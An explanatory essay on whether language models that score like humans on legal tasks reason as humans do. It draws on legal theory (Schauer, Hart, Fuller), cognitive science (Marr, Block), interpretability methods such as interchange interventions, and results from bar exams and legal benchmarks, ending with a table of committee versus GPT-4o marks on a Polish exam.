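# Do AI systems that match humans on legal tasks reason as humans do?

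## How lawyers apply rules and how language models answer legal questions

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer legal questions in fluent prose, and researchers compare their answers with those of ordinary people, law students and judges. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave people and LLMs vignettes, which are short cases invented for an experiment. In one vignette, a restaurant owner posts the rule "No Dogs Permitted" to prevent noisy interruptions by unruly pets, and Derek, who is blind, comes in with a well-trained guide dog. The people and the LLMs rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Derek broke the rule.

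Suppose a person and a model both answer 2, meaning that he more or less didn't. The person may have thought that a quiet dog disturbs nobody, felt sympathy for Derek, or remembered that guide dogs can go where pets cannot. *Exploring the rules of animal accommodations in public spaces* (Rothstein, 2024) notes that this was the traditional American exception. The model may have computed something that corresponds to the thought about a quiet dog, but it may also have produced the digit because its training text contained the same puzzle with an answer. The puzzle was already in a footnote to *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), which has a well-behaved seeing-eye dog and a "No dogs allowed" restaurant. We can't tell from the two answers alone which of these processes produced them.

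### The parts of legal reasoning

American lawyers often break legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) uses IRAC to sort 162 test tasks for LLMs, and *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) describes it as increasingly common in legal benchmarks and prompts. In *LegalBench*'s worked example, Amy sues a company, BusinessMart, in a federal court. The court may hear the case only if the parties are citizens of different states, so the issue is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The rule, from the Supreme Court decision *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and control it. BusinessMart sells mostly in Texas and has a factory in Florida, but its chief executive and board work in California. Applying the rule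 means recognizing that the chief executive and board are the people it refers to and that the Texas sales don't matter. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

Finding the rule is a separate skill from applying it. In Derek's case, a lawyer would check whether a disability statute overrides the notice on the wall. The vignette supplies the rule, so an answer to it does not show whether the respondent could have found the law unaided.

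Interpretation means deciding what a rule's words cover, such as whether "dog" includes a wolf hybrid. Rule application comes next and means deciding whether a given set of facts falls under the rule. The two overlap in practice, and many of the experiments covered here test them together.

Courts also look to earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, which is following an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, which is following it because they are similar. If a court has allowed a guide dog into a café, precedent covers the next guide dog. Admitting a dog that warns its owner of seizures would probably require an analogy, and someone has to decide which similarities matter.

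Finally, lawyers give reasons, while a correct answer can come with almost none. Guha and colleagues grade explanations separately for errors and for analysis. For example, Alice sells Bob her bike, and the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, an American set of rules on the sale of goods, governs the contract. An explanation that restates the facts and the rule and then concludes that the Code governs has no errors, but it also has no analysis, because it omits the one inference needed to reach that conclusion, that a bike is a good.

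### Text, purpose and what judges do with them

A rule's text is what its words say, and its purpose is the aim its maker had. Because the two usually lead to the same verdict, the restaurant vignette, which involves a ban on dogs, has four versions to distinguish them. Joe brings an unruly dog and violates both the text and the purpose. Steve dines with colleagues and no animal, and violates neither. Derek's dog violates the text but does nothing the owner wanted to prevent. Bill brings a naughty pet monkey, the kind of nuisance the owner had in mind, but the text doesn't cover it because it isn't a dog.

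Schauer explains why such gaps recur. A rule is a generalisation. The owner wants quiet and bans dogs as a stand-in for noise, so the rule covers some harmless animals (it is over-inclusive) and misses some noisy ones (it is under-inclusive). On his account, it is a real rule only if people treat the generalisation as a reason in its own right, even where it doesn't serve its purpose. Someone who treats it as a rule of thumb and decides each case by the rule's purpose is, in his term, a particularist. A middle position is to decide case by case but count the value of having a settled rule as one of the considerations.

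At the restaurant, the particularist lets Derek in because his dog is quiet. The person in the middle probably does too, after considering whether exceptions will weaken the notice's effect. The strict rule-follower holds that Derek broke the rule, unless a higher rule overrides it. So even humans can reach the same verdict by different reasoning.

The cases of Derek and Bill are also asymmetrical. Schauer observes that an official who narrows a rule to admit a guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who stretches it to keep out bears and pigs, though he adds that this rests on a view about which mistakes by officials are worse. An experiment that combined the two kinds of conflict into one score would miss the difference.

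The best-known dispute about text and purpose concerns a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined in 1958. A car is plainly a vehicle and falls within what Hart called the core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars lie in a "penumbra" where the word doesn't settle whether the rule applies. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, responded with the example of a working truck from the Second World War that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller argued that no one could tell whether the rule applied to it without asking what the rule was for. He thought a noisy car seems like an easy case only because any likely purpose, such as quiet or safety, would exclude it. If he was right, people consider purpose in easy cases without noticing,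 so a respondent's answer to an easy case can't show whether the respondent relied on the rule's wording or its purpose.

Fuller gave a second example with the same structure as Derek and Bill. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man falls asleep upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has laid out a blanket and pillow for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Although only the first man slept, the statute was meant to stop only people like the second.

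Hart's core relies on ordinary meaning, which is what a legal text would convey to an ordinary speaker. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, described in a concurring opinion how he had asked LLMs for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), treat this as one of several experiments in delegating interpretation to machines, and object to them all.

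Some legal directions leave much more to the judgment of the person applying them than others do. Schauer imagines a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour. She has to find out little more than how fast the car was going. If she is told instead to "ensure safe driving", she has to judge what is safe. Lawyers call the first direction a rule and the second a standard. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) discusses the drawbacks of standards and cites Montana's former standard for daytime driving, "reasonable and prudent", under which drivers learned exactly what the law required of them only afterwards, from a court or an agency. Standards make it harder to grade a model, because competent people can apply the same standard differently.

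Legal theorists disagree about how far rules determine what real judges decide. Formalists hold that judges decide by legal rules, while realists hold that sympathy, policy and other facts outside the rules also play a part. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) recounts an Irish case that fits either view. Roderick Jones, an Australian, applied for citizenship under a statute that required a year's "continuous residence". The High Court consulted the Oxford English Dictionary and held that a single day trip abroad would break the year. The Court of Appeal found this "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks away. A formalist would say that the Court of Appeal read the statute better, while a realist would suspect that it found the High Court's result unreasonable and worked back from there. The judgment doesn't settle the question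 because, as Flanagan and colleagues point out, the Court of Appeal never explained what led it to set the wording aside.

Hart used his park example to criticize the realists. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart thought that many of them focused on difficult appeals and overlooked how much law is applied routinely. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, had already acknowledged this, writing that litigated cases bear the same relation to the mass of disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". A test for LLMs can be skewed in the same way if it is built from appeals, which over-represent the penumbra. LegalBench instead includes only questions with an objectively correct answer, so it would exclude Fuller's truck.

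### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Grimmelmann and colleagues report that after the words "have a nice", OpenAI's babbage-02 model gives "day" a probability of 47.7%, "weekend" 9.8%, "evening" 2.7% and "thusly" 0.000023%. A sampling program then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a sentence or a whole judicial opinion.

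Temperature is a setting on the sampling program. In the usual scheme, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1, "day" is about five times as likely as "weekend". At *T* = 0.5 it is about 24 times as likely, and at *T* = 2 only about twice. At zero, the program takes the most probable token. Changing the temperature does not change the network's own estimates. Researchers sometimes put a question to one model many times and treat the answers like a crowd's. Nunes and colleagues, for example, ran 240 instances of each model in their first experiment. A crowd's answers vary because people differ, but part of the variation in a model's answers comes from the temperature setting.

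The probabilities come from training the network, which in nearly all current LLMs is a transformer. In pretraining, software gives the network text with a word missing and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the missing word more probable. After billions of examples, the weights reflect grammar, style and larger patterns, such as putting a claim before its evidence. The training text probably includes published experiments. Nunes and colleagues warn that the exact wording of vignettes given to human participants is often available on the open web, where developers gather their data.

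A pretrained network continues text, so if it is given Derek's case, it might well produce another vignette instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on sample instructions with good replies, and usually also on ratings of its own replies by people or other models, to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. This instruction training is another possible source of human-like verdicts. If raters favoured answers they found sensible, a model could come to agree with them about guide dogs without drawing on legal texts.

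A developer or researcher can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question. One system prompt that Nunes and colleagues used was "You are a participant in a study about rule violation." The network computes its probabilities from text that includes the system prompt, so changing the prompt can alter the verdict on Derek even if the facts about Derek stay the same.

In the simplest set-up, the model gives its verdict as a single token, the digit, without writing out any reasoning first. Developers train reasoning models to write intermediate text first, called a chain of thought, in which the model may restate the rule, try out a reading and then reject it. The final digit then depends on this text as well as the prompt. Some of these models have a reasoning-effort setting that roughly controls how much of this text they write. Nunes and colleagues varied this setting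 instead of temperature for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, because the developers either didn't support changing the temperature or advised against it. A chain of thought looks like a lawyer's written reasoning, but it may not be an accurate record of what produced the verdict.

### As well as humans, or as humans do

A model can equal or beat human scores on a set of legal questions without reaching its answers as humans do. For example, it might earn a good student's marks by recalling published answers. A model could also reason as humans do and still score poorly, since one that reasoned exactly as a weak student does would fail the exam.

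Nunes and colleagues give the example of a teacher who sets an exam made up of the homework questions. Students could then get high marks by learning the material or by memorising answers without gaining an ability that extends to new cases. New questions on the same material would be much better evidence of learning, but they would not show how a student reached the answers, since two people can master the same rule and apply it in different ways. Grimmelmann and colleagues go further and say that LLMs produce plausible opinions by a process alien to traditional legal reasoning. Exam marks alone can neither establish nor refute that claim, because it is about process.

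Whether AI systems match humans also depends on which humans are meant. The first experiment by Nunes and colleagues tested 115 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Their original vignettes came from an earlier study by Flanagan and colleagues, which had 2,180 online workers and 293 law students. The 127 students in that study's first experiment came from an introductory course, so they had little more legal training than anybody else. Neither sample was made up of judges. LegalBench instead compares models' answers with those that legal professionals have marked as correct.

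The right human baseline depends on the question. For ordinary meaning, it is the lay speaker, and a judge's training may even get in the way. For whether a statute entitles Derek to bring his dog in, it is someone who knows the statute. Law students fall somewhere between, depending on how far along they are. Judges are the obvious standard for deciding cases, but they can disagree. A model that sided with the Irish High Court on "continuous residence" would have agreed with one judge and been wrong according to the court above.

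## What it means for two reasoners to be alike, and how to test it

A claim that an LLM reasons as a lawyer does could be about its verdicts, the steps that lead to them, or the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, drew these distinctions for any machine that processes information. His computational level concerns the problem the machine solves, his algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows and how it represents information, and his implementation level concerns the hardware. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates them with his example of a cash register. The problem is addition, so the order in which the cashier enters the prices doesn't affect the total. The procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when their sum exceeds nine, and the hardware is wires and transistors. A shopkeeper with a pencil can follow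 the same procedure without transistors, and a child counting on her fingers can get the same total by a different procedure.

In the restaurant, the problem is to reach a verdict from the rule and the facts. Someone who considers only the rule's wording and someone who considers only its purpose are solving different problems, since they disagree about Derek's guide dog and Bill's monkey. Two people who agree about all four cases might still solve the same problem by different procedures. One might check whether a guide dog is a dog, ask whether it would disturb anyone, and weigh the two answers. The other might remember a similar case and adjust for the differences. Nobody disputes that people and LLMs differ in implementation, since people use neurons and LLMs use computer chips.

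Marr (1976) wrote in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware available to run it. People and LLMs have very different hardware, so facing the same legal problem is only a weak reason to expect them to use the same algorithm.

### Three kinds of similarity

Two reasoners are behaviourally similar if they give the same answers across cases, including the same wrong answers, and respond in the same way when a case is changed. Such similarity is evidence about which problem a system solves. The errors matter because two accurate respondents will often agree whatever their methods. If a person and a model each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 for those both get right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for those both get wrong).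 Only agreement above 82% would suggest that they tend to get the same questions wrong.

Two systems are architecturally similar if they have similar designs, including their parts, memory and flow of computation. Architectural similarity falls somewhere between Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels, because a system's design limits the procedures it can run but does not determine which one it runs. Two systems are mechanistically similar if they produce answers through similar internal steps and representations, so mechanistic similarity belongs to the algorithmic level.

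Even deciding whether two LLMs share a mechanism takes some care. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two networks might correspond. They might do the same job, sit in the same position, appear at the same point in training, interact with other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry in the network's weights or activity. Trott studied attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on other tokens in the text, focusing on heads that draw on the immediately preceding token. The study covered four sizes of a small model, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. These heads appeared at much the same stage of training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied more. A brain has no attention heads, so a comparison with people probably has to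 rely on whether some part does the same job and feeds into later steps in the same way.

### Why the same answers can come from different processes

The best-known argument that behaviour doesn't settle how something thinks comes from Block (1981). *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three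 lines, and the process repeats. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints.

A legal version of Block's machine would store a good judge's verdict on every vignette short enough to fit on a page. It would match the judge on all of them, including cases that have never come up, without ever applying a rule. Nobody could build it, because even twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand can form 10⁸⁰ sequences, and no LLM has nearly enough weights to store a separate answer for each. So an LLM can't be Block's machine, although it can have memorised answers to the particular vignettes that researchers use. Block's example shows that sensible answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that any actual system lacks intelligence.

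Block also didn't think that a reasoner has to work as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists on both sides then find that Martian and human minds run on very different mechanisms. Block writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

The Martians illustrate multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use it to criticise a common inference in neuroscience. The inference starts from the premise that if a model's outputs correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, then the model does what humans do. Researchers find such a correlation and conclude that the model does what humans do.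 The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin argue that nobody really believes the premise. For example, a network may classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no human can see. Humans don't do this, so the premise would imply that the network's outputs don't correlate with human ones after all. Researchers don't draw that conclusion, and say instead that the network needs different training or a different design.

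A model that reasons as humans do will probably reach verdicts that correlate with theirs. But inferring a shared process from that correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring from a wet street that it has rained when somebody may have washed it. A wet street is still some evidence of rain, and better evidence in a town where nobody washes the streets. Likewise, matching verdicts support a shared process only to the extent that other explanations would have predicted a mismatch.

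### Whether the process matters

Some philosophers would reply that a rich enough match in behaviour is all we mean by understanding. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a language speaker, we could credit it with knowledge of the language "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its mechanisms were entirely different. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, often argue similarly that an internal difference that could never affect behaviour can't affect whether something is intelligent. On this view, a model that applied rules well to any new case, and could answer any follow-up question about them, would understand rules. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes.

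Functionalists don't have to accept the lookup machine as intelligent, though. A causal role includes a state's relations to other internal states, and nothing in a list of stored conversations plays the role of believing that a guide dog is a dog. The reply also concerns understanding rather than likeness. Dummett's robot understands language but works nothing like we do, so someone could accept everything he says and still not know whether LLMs reason as humans do.

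In *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, Janeček, a law lecturer at Bristol, argues that lawyers can't rely on an LLM's reading of a legal text without a causal theory of how the model arrived at it, and that benchmark scores can't replace such a theory. Yet he also writes that lawyers aren't interested in one another's internal mental processes, only in whether an interpretation is defensible by accepted methods. He therefore seems to hold models to a standard that no human judge meets. He would presumably answer that lawyers have agreed methods for justifying an interpretation but none for using an LLM to produce one.

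### Why different answers can hide a shared ability

The opposite mistake is also possible. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A fluent speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" without having lost the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so poor motor control seems to hide what they know. Sometimes poor performance does reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases but not the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the underlying ability.

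Firestone therefore recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on the humans, or adapt the task to each. The problem arises with rule vignettes too. In their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues dropped 992 of GPT-4o's ratings because the model had failed an attention check, a question meant to catch participants who aren't following the instructions. That failure may be weak evidence of whether GPT-4o can apply a rule.

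Researchers can also judge nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". A legal example would be comparing an LLM with an ideal judge who is never swayed by sympathy.

### Four explanations of a match

A model whose ratings match people's on all four restaurant cases may have memorised the answers, or it may be relying on shallow cues, which are features that usually accompany the right answer but don't make it right. Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code by looking for key words. "My father is afraid of everybody" could produce the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Similarly,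 an LLM might give a low rating to any vignette that mentions blindness. It would then match people on Derek but not on a blind man with an unruly pet.

If neither explanation holds, the model may have conceptual competence, a general ability to apply the concept to new cases. Nunes and colleagues say that competent answers must respond to relevant differences and not to irrelevant ones, and that resembling humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. A competent model might combine a rule's wording and purpose as people do, or by a different procedure.

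Time pressure helps separate these explanations because it affects people and models differently. Flanagan and colleagues found that people who had to answer within 4 seconds relied less on a rule's text than people who had to wait 15 seconds. Telling a model that it has 4 seconds doesn't shorten its computation if it answers with a single token either way. Nunes and colleagues therefore describe this route to the verdict as "blocked" for LLMs. Researchers can also copy a model's internal state from one case into another and check whether the verdict changes.

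| Explanation of the match | New cases | Irrelevant rewording | Instruction to hurry | Moving internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of memorised answers | The match weakens as cases depart from published ones | The verdict may change once the wording stops resembling the memorised text | The model repeats the published human pattern, if its training text included it | No state for "text violated" works the same way across cases |
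| Reliance on shallow cues | The match holds only where the cue still goes with the right answer | The verdict changes when the rewording adds or removes the cue | The verdict changes if words about hurrying act as a cue | Moving the cue's state changes the verdict even where the rule gives no reason to |
| Competence by a different procedure | The match holds | The verdict stays steady | The verdict stays steady | The verdict changes as some other procedure predicts |
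| Competence by the same procedure | The match holds | The verdict stays steady | The verdict stays steady, but a real cut in computation changes it as haste changes people's | The verdict changes as the human procedure predicts |

The instruction to hurry is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A model told to act as a study participant might predict how a hurried person would answer and give that answer, without having memorised the experiment. A model can also fit different rows on different questions, for instance if it recalls the verdict on a guide dog but works out the verdict on a dog that warns of seizures.

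### Moving "text violated" from one case to another

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a test of whether a network implements a given procedure. The test is based on causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. The researcher writes the procedure as a set of variables that depend on one another, then searches the network for places that might hold each variable. To test a place, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the internal state there, then runs it on another input, the base, with the state at that place replaced by the recorded one. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the network implements the procedure, its output should change exactly as the procedure's output would if the matching variable were replaced in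 the same way.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. When it runs on 4, 5 and 6, the place that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers should contain 9. If the researcher copies that state into the run on 1, 2 and 3, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct total for either input.

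The restaurant cases allow the same kind of test. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model works out separately whether the conduct violates the rule's text (*T* = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether it violates the purpose (*P* = 1 or 0), and then computes

rating = 1 + 4*T* + 2*P*.

The weights, invented for this example, give Joe's unruly dog a rating of 7, Derek's guide dog 5, Bill's monkey 3 and Steve's dinner 1. Suppose the researcher uses Derek's case as the source and Bill's as the base, copying the state for *T*, which holds "text violated", from Derek's case into Bill's and leaving everything else alone. The model then has *T* = 1 from Derek and *P* = 1 from Bill, so the rating should rise from 3 to 7. Conversely, copying Bill's "text not violated" into Derek's case should lower the rating from 5 to 1.

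Another model that has memorised one score for each type of case gives the same four ratings, so these questions alone can't distinguish the two models. But its internal state records only which type of case it is rating. Moving that state from Derek's case to Bill's transfers Derek's whole score, and Bill's rating becomes 5 instead of 7.

Researchers summarise many such swaps as interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion in which the network and the procedure give the same output. A model can get a middling score without implementing the procedure. There are twelve ways to choose one of the four cases as the base and a different one as the source. In four of them, both cases have the same value of *P* and the memorising model gives the predicted rating, so it would score 33%.

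Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several words such as "every", "no" and "not every". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, while one with an older design got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT-based network partly implemented the logical procedure behind the correct answers, but revealed no such structure in the weaker network. This method goes further than probing, in which researchers train a small extra model to read a variable off a network's internal states, because a probe can find information that the network holds but never uses.

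Passing the test isn't proof, however. A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often train a mathematical map to pick it out. If the map is flexible enough, it can find a procedure that isn't there. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they reached 100% accuracy on a language task with models that had learned nothing because their weights were still random.

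Restricting the map to simple linear functions helps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that such a map can still make an irrelevant feature look like a cause. They imagine adding to an ordinary language model a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no effect on anything else. A map can combine this neuron with the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are", and swaps will then make it look as if gender controls the verb. Their experiments found such spurious features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the restaurant, a map might combine a state that separates dogs from monkeys with an unrelated state that raises any rating. Moving Derek's state into Bill's case could then give the predicted 7 even if the model never used the difference between dogs and monkeys to apply the rule. One safeguard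 would be to try the same map on a different rule, such as a ban on shoes, where telling dogs from monkeys doesn't help.

A clear pass would still be evidence only about the model. Researchers can't copy the representation of "text violated" from a person's brain in one case and insert it in another. The human procedure they look for in the model is a hypothesis, based mostly on people's answers, errors and response times. So a claim that a model uses the same procedure as people can't be better supported than the psychological account of how people apply rules.

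### Why asking doesn't settle it

Nunes and colleagues think neither people nor models can reliably report how they reached a decision, although asking them would be simpler. They compare it to asking people to explain how their own vision works by introspection, which reveals little about how the eye and brain produce what they see. Someone who says she let Derek in because of the rule's purpose may have felt sorry for him and found the reason afterwards.

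A model's stated reasons are also hard to interpret because its training text probably contains many explanations of verdicts in terms of wording and purpose. The model could write one whether it recalled the verdict, reacted to a cue or applied the rule. Block's machine is the extreme case. If the judge asked how it had reached a verdict, it would print a thoughtful account stored by its programmers, even though it had only looked up a line. Stated reasons can still be useful evidence if researchers check them against something else, for example by removing the fact a model cites and seeing whether its verdict changes.

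## What exam and benchmark scores show

The claim that LLMs match humans at law comes largely from GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing exam that most American states use. The exam has a multiple-choice test, essays, and a practical part where candidates draft documents such as client letters. Daniel Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored above the passing mark. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues point out in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) that the multiple-choice parts dominated this result.

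Eric Martínez later re-estimated GPT-4's percentile, which is the share of test-takers who scored lower. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), more conservative ways of converting its marks into a percentile put it around the 40th to 60th. This weakens the claim of parity but doesn't refute it, because GPT-4 would still be about as good as a typical candidate, though not necessarily as good as a practising lawyer.

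A bar exam mark combines several skills, which the LegalBench tasks from 2023 test separately. In some tasks, a model must recall a rule, such as the four requirements for a class action in a US federal court. In others, it is given the rule and must state only the outcome. GPT-4 did much better when given the rule, averaging 89.9 out of 100 on outcomes and 59.2 on recall. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, though, so the scores aren't a clean comparison of the two skills.

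Guha and colleagues also asked three models to explain their answers, and someone with legal training marked the explanations. GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, averaged 78 for correct outcomes, but 58.5 for explanations without errors and 44.2 for explanations that contained any analysis. GPT-4 did better on both measures of explanation, with 82.2 and 79.7. In one task, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000, and the model has to decide whether a federal court may hear the case. The parties must come from different states and the claim must exceed $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered no because the sum was too small, which would earn full credit if only the outcome were marked, but it also wrote that the parties failed the first condition "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states".

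### Multiple-choice tests

*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models with six legal professionals on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law. The professionals averaged 87.8%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 64.6%. The gap was widest on questions about legal application, where the professionals scored 89.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.9%.

Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that small and older models lagged well behind professionals, but it is weak evidence about the best models, even those available when the results came out in December 2025. Eight of the twelve models tested were small, with about nine billion weights or fewer, such as Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B. Two more, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, were cheap versions of OpenAI's models. Only DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were large, and both were about a year old when the results came out.

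*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) uses a much larger human comparison group, the people who took Japan's 2026 bar exam. They averaged 118.1 points out of 175 on the short-answer paper, which is multiple choice, and needed at least 99 to pass. An open model with 27 billion weights scored 88. When a search program added relevant legal texts to its prompt, it scored 104, still well below the human average. Its five-point margin over the pass mark may be luck, because repeated runs of the same system differed by 10 to 16 points.

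*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for larger models, built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Each question lists several legal statements, and each option is a different combination of them. With 16 options, guessing would get about 6% right. Among the newer models added since the paper came out, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4%. Both were released in the winter of 2025–26, and their developers have since released stronger models.

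The number of answer options greatly affects a model's score. Fan and colleagues took 385 questions with five statements each and changed only how many options the models could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right with four options and 35.6% with 32. Fan and colleagues suspect that models guess or pick up on misleading signals when there are few options.

A simpler explanation for the drop is the number of options. The longest version offers all 32 true-or-false combinations of five statements, so the model has to judge every statement correctly. With only four options, two or three correct judgments may be enough to eliminate the wrong ones. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right about 35% of the time. Students would presumably do worse with 32 options too, so the drop isn't evidence that models reason differently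 from them.

All the models also did worse on questions that asked which statements were incorrect. They may handle negation badly, or these questions may have been harder, since they were not reworded versions of the others. A comparison with the original students would help, but the university's restrictions kept their marks out of the dataset.

### Questions the model may have seen

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training text. Memorizing the law itself doesn't count as contamination, since students do that too. Fan and colleagues downloaded the 2016 to 2023 Zurich exams from a public website, so developers may also have collected them. Guha and colleagues warn that some LegalBench tasks may have been in the training text of the commercial models they tested.

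One way to check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on old and new exam papers. The Japanese papers from 2019 to 2023 had been public for years, while the 2026 paper became public only in the middle of that year. Without the search program, the model in *XLaw-JP-27B* averaged 83.4 on the old papers and 88 on the new one, whereas memorised answers should have made it better on the old ones. With the search program, it scored between 104 and 131 on the old papers and 104 on the new one, which is less reassuring. Papers also vary in difficulty (the pass mark was 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026), so a comparison across years can miss a modest amount of memorisation.

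Writing new questions is a better safeguard, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this for a mock Thai bar exam in early 2026. Before the exam, three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three essay questions on civil and commercial law, with reference answers. Eight LLMs and 42 law students answered them. The examiners marked all the essays without knowing that any came from an LLM.

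Out of 30 points, the models averaged 13.1 and the students 12.0. The best model got 20 and the best student 21. A conventional pass would be 15, so the average model and the average student both failed. The questions were new, the answers were essays and the marking was blind, so this is much better evidence of parity than GPT-4's bar result. But the comparison was only with students, on three questions from one area of law. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may understate what current models would get.

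### Who marks written answers

Fan and colleagues also used open-ended questions from the Zurich exams. GPT-5 averaged 70.2 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 and GPT-4o 56.9. Other LLMs graded the answers, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how well those LLMs mark legal writing.

A Polish experiment gives reason for doubt. Karp and colleagues tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years' experience. The models took the exam after the human candidates, under the same time limits, and the researchers didn't know the questions in advance. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test, but the examining committee expected more than 90%.

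In the written part, the models drafted a judgment from a set of facts and needed 50 out of 100 points to pass. The official committee marked the three drafts. Karp and colleagues also gave the drafts to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Total from the committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o (of 100) | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
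|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

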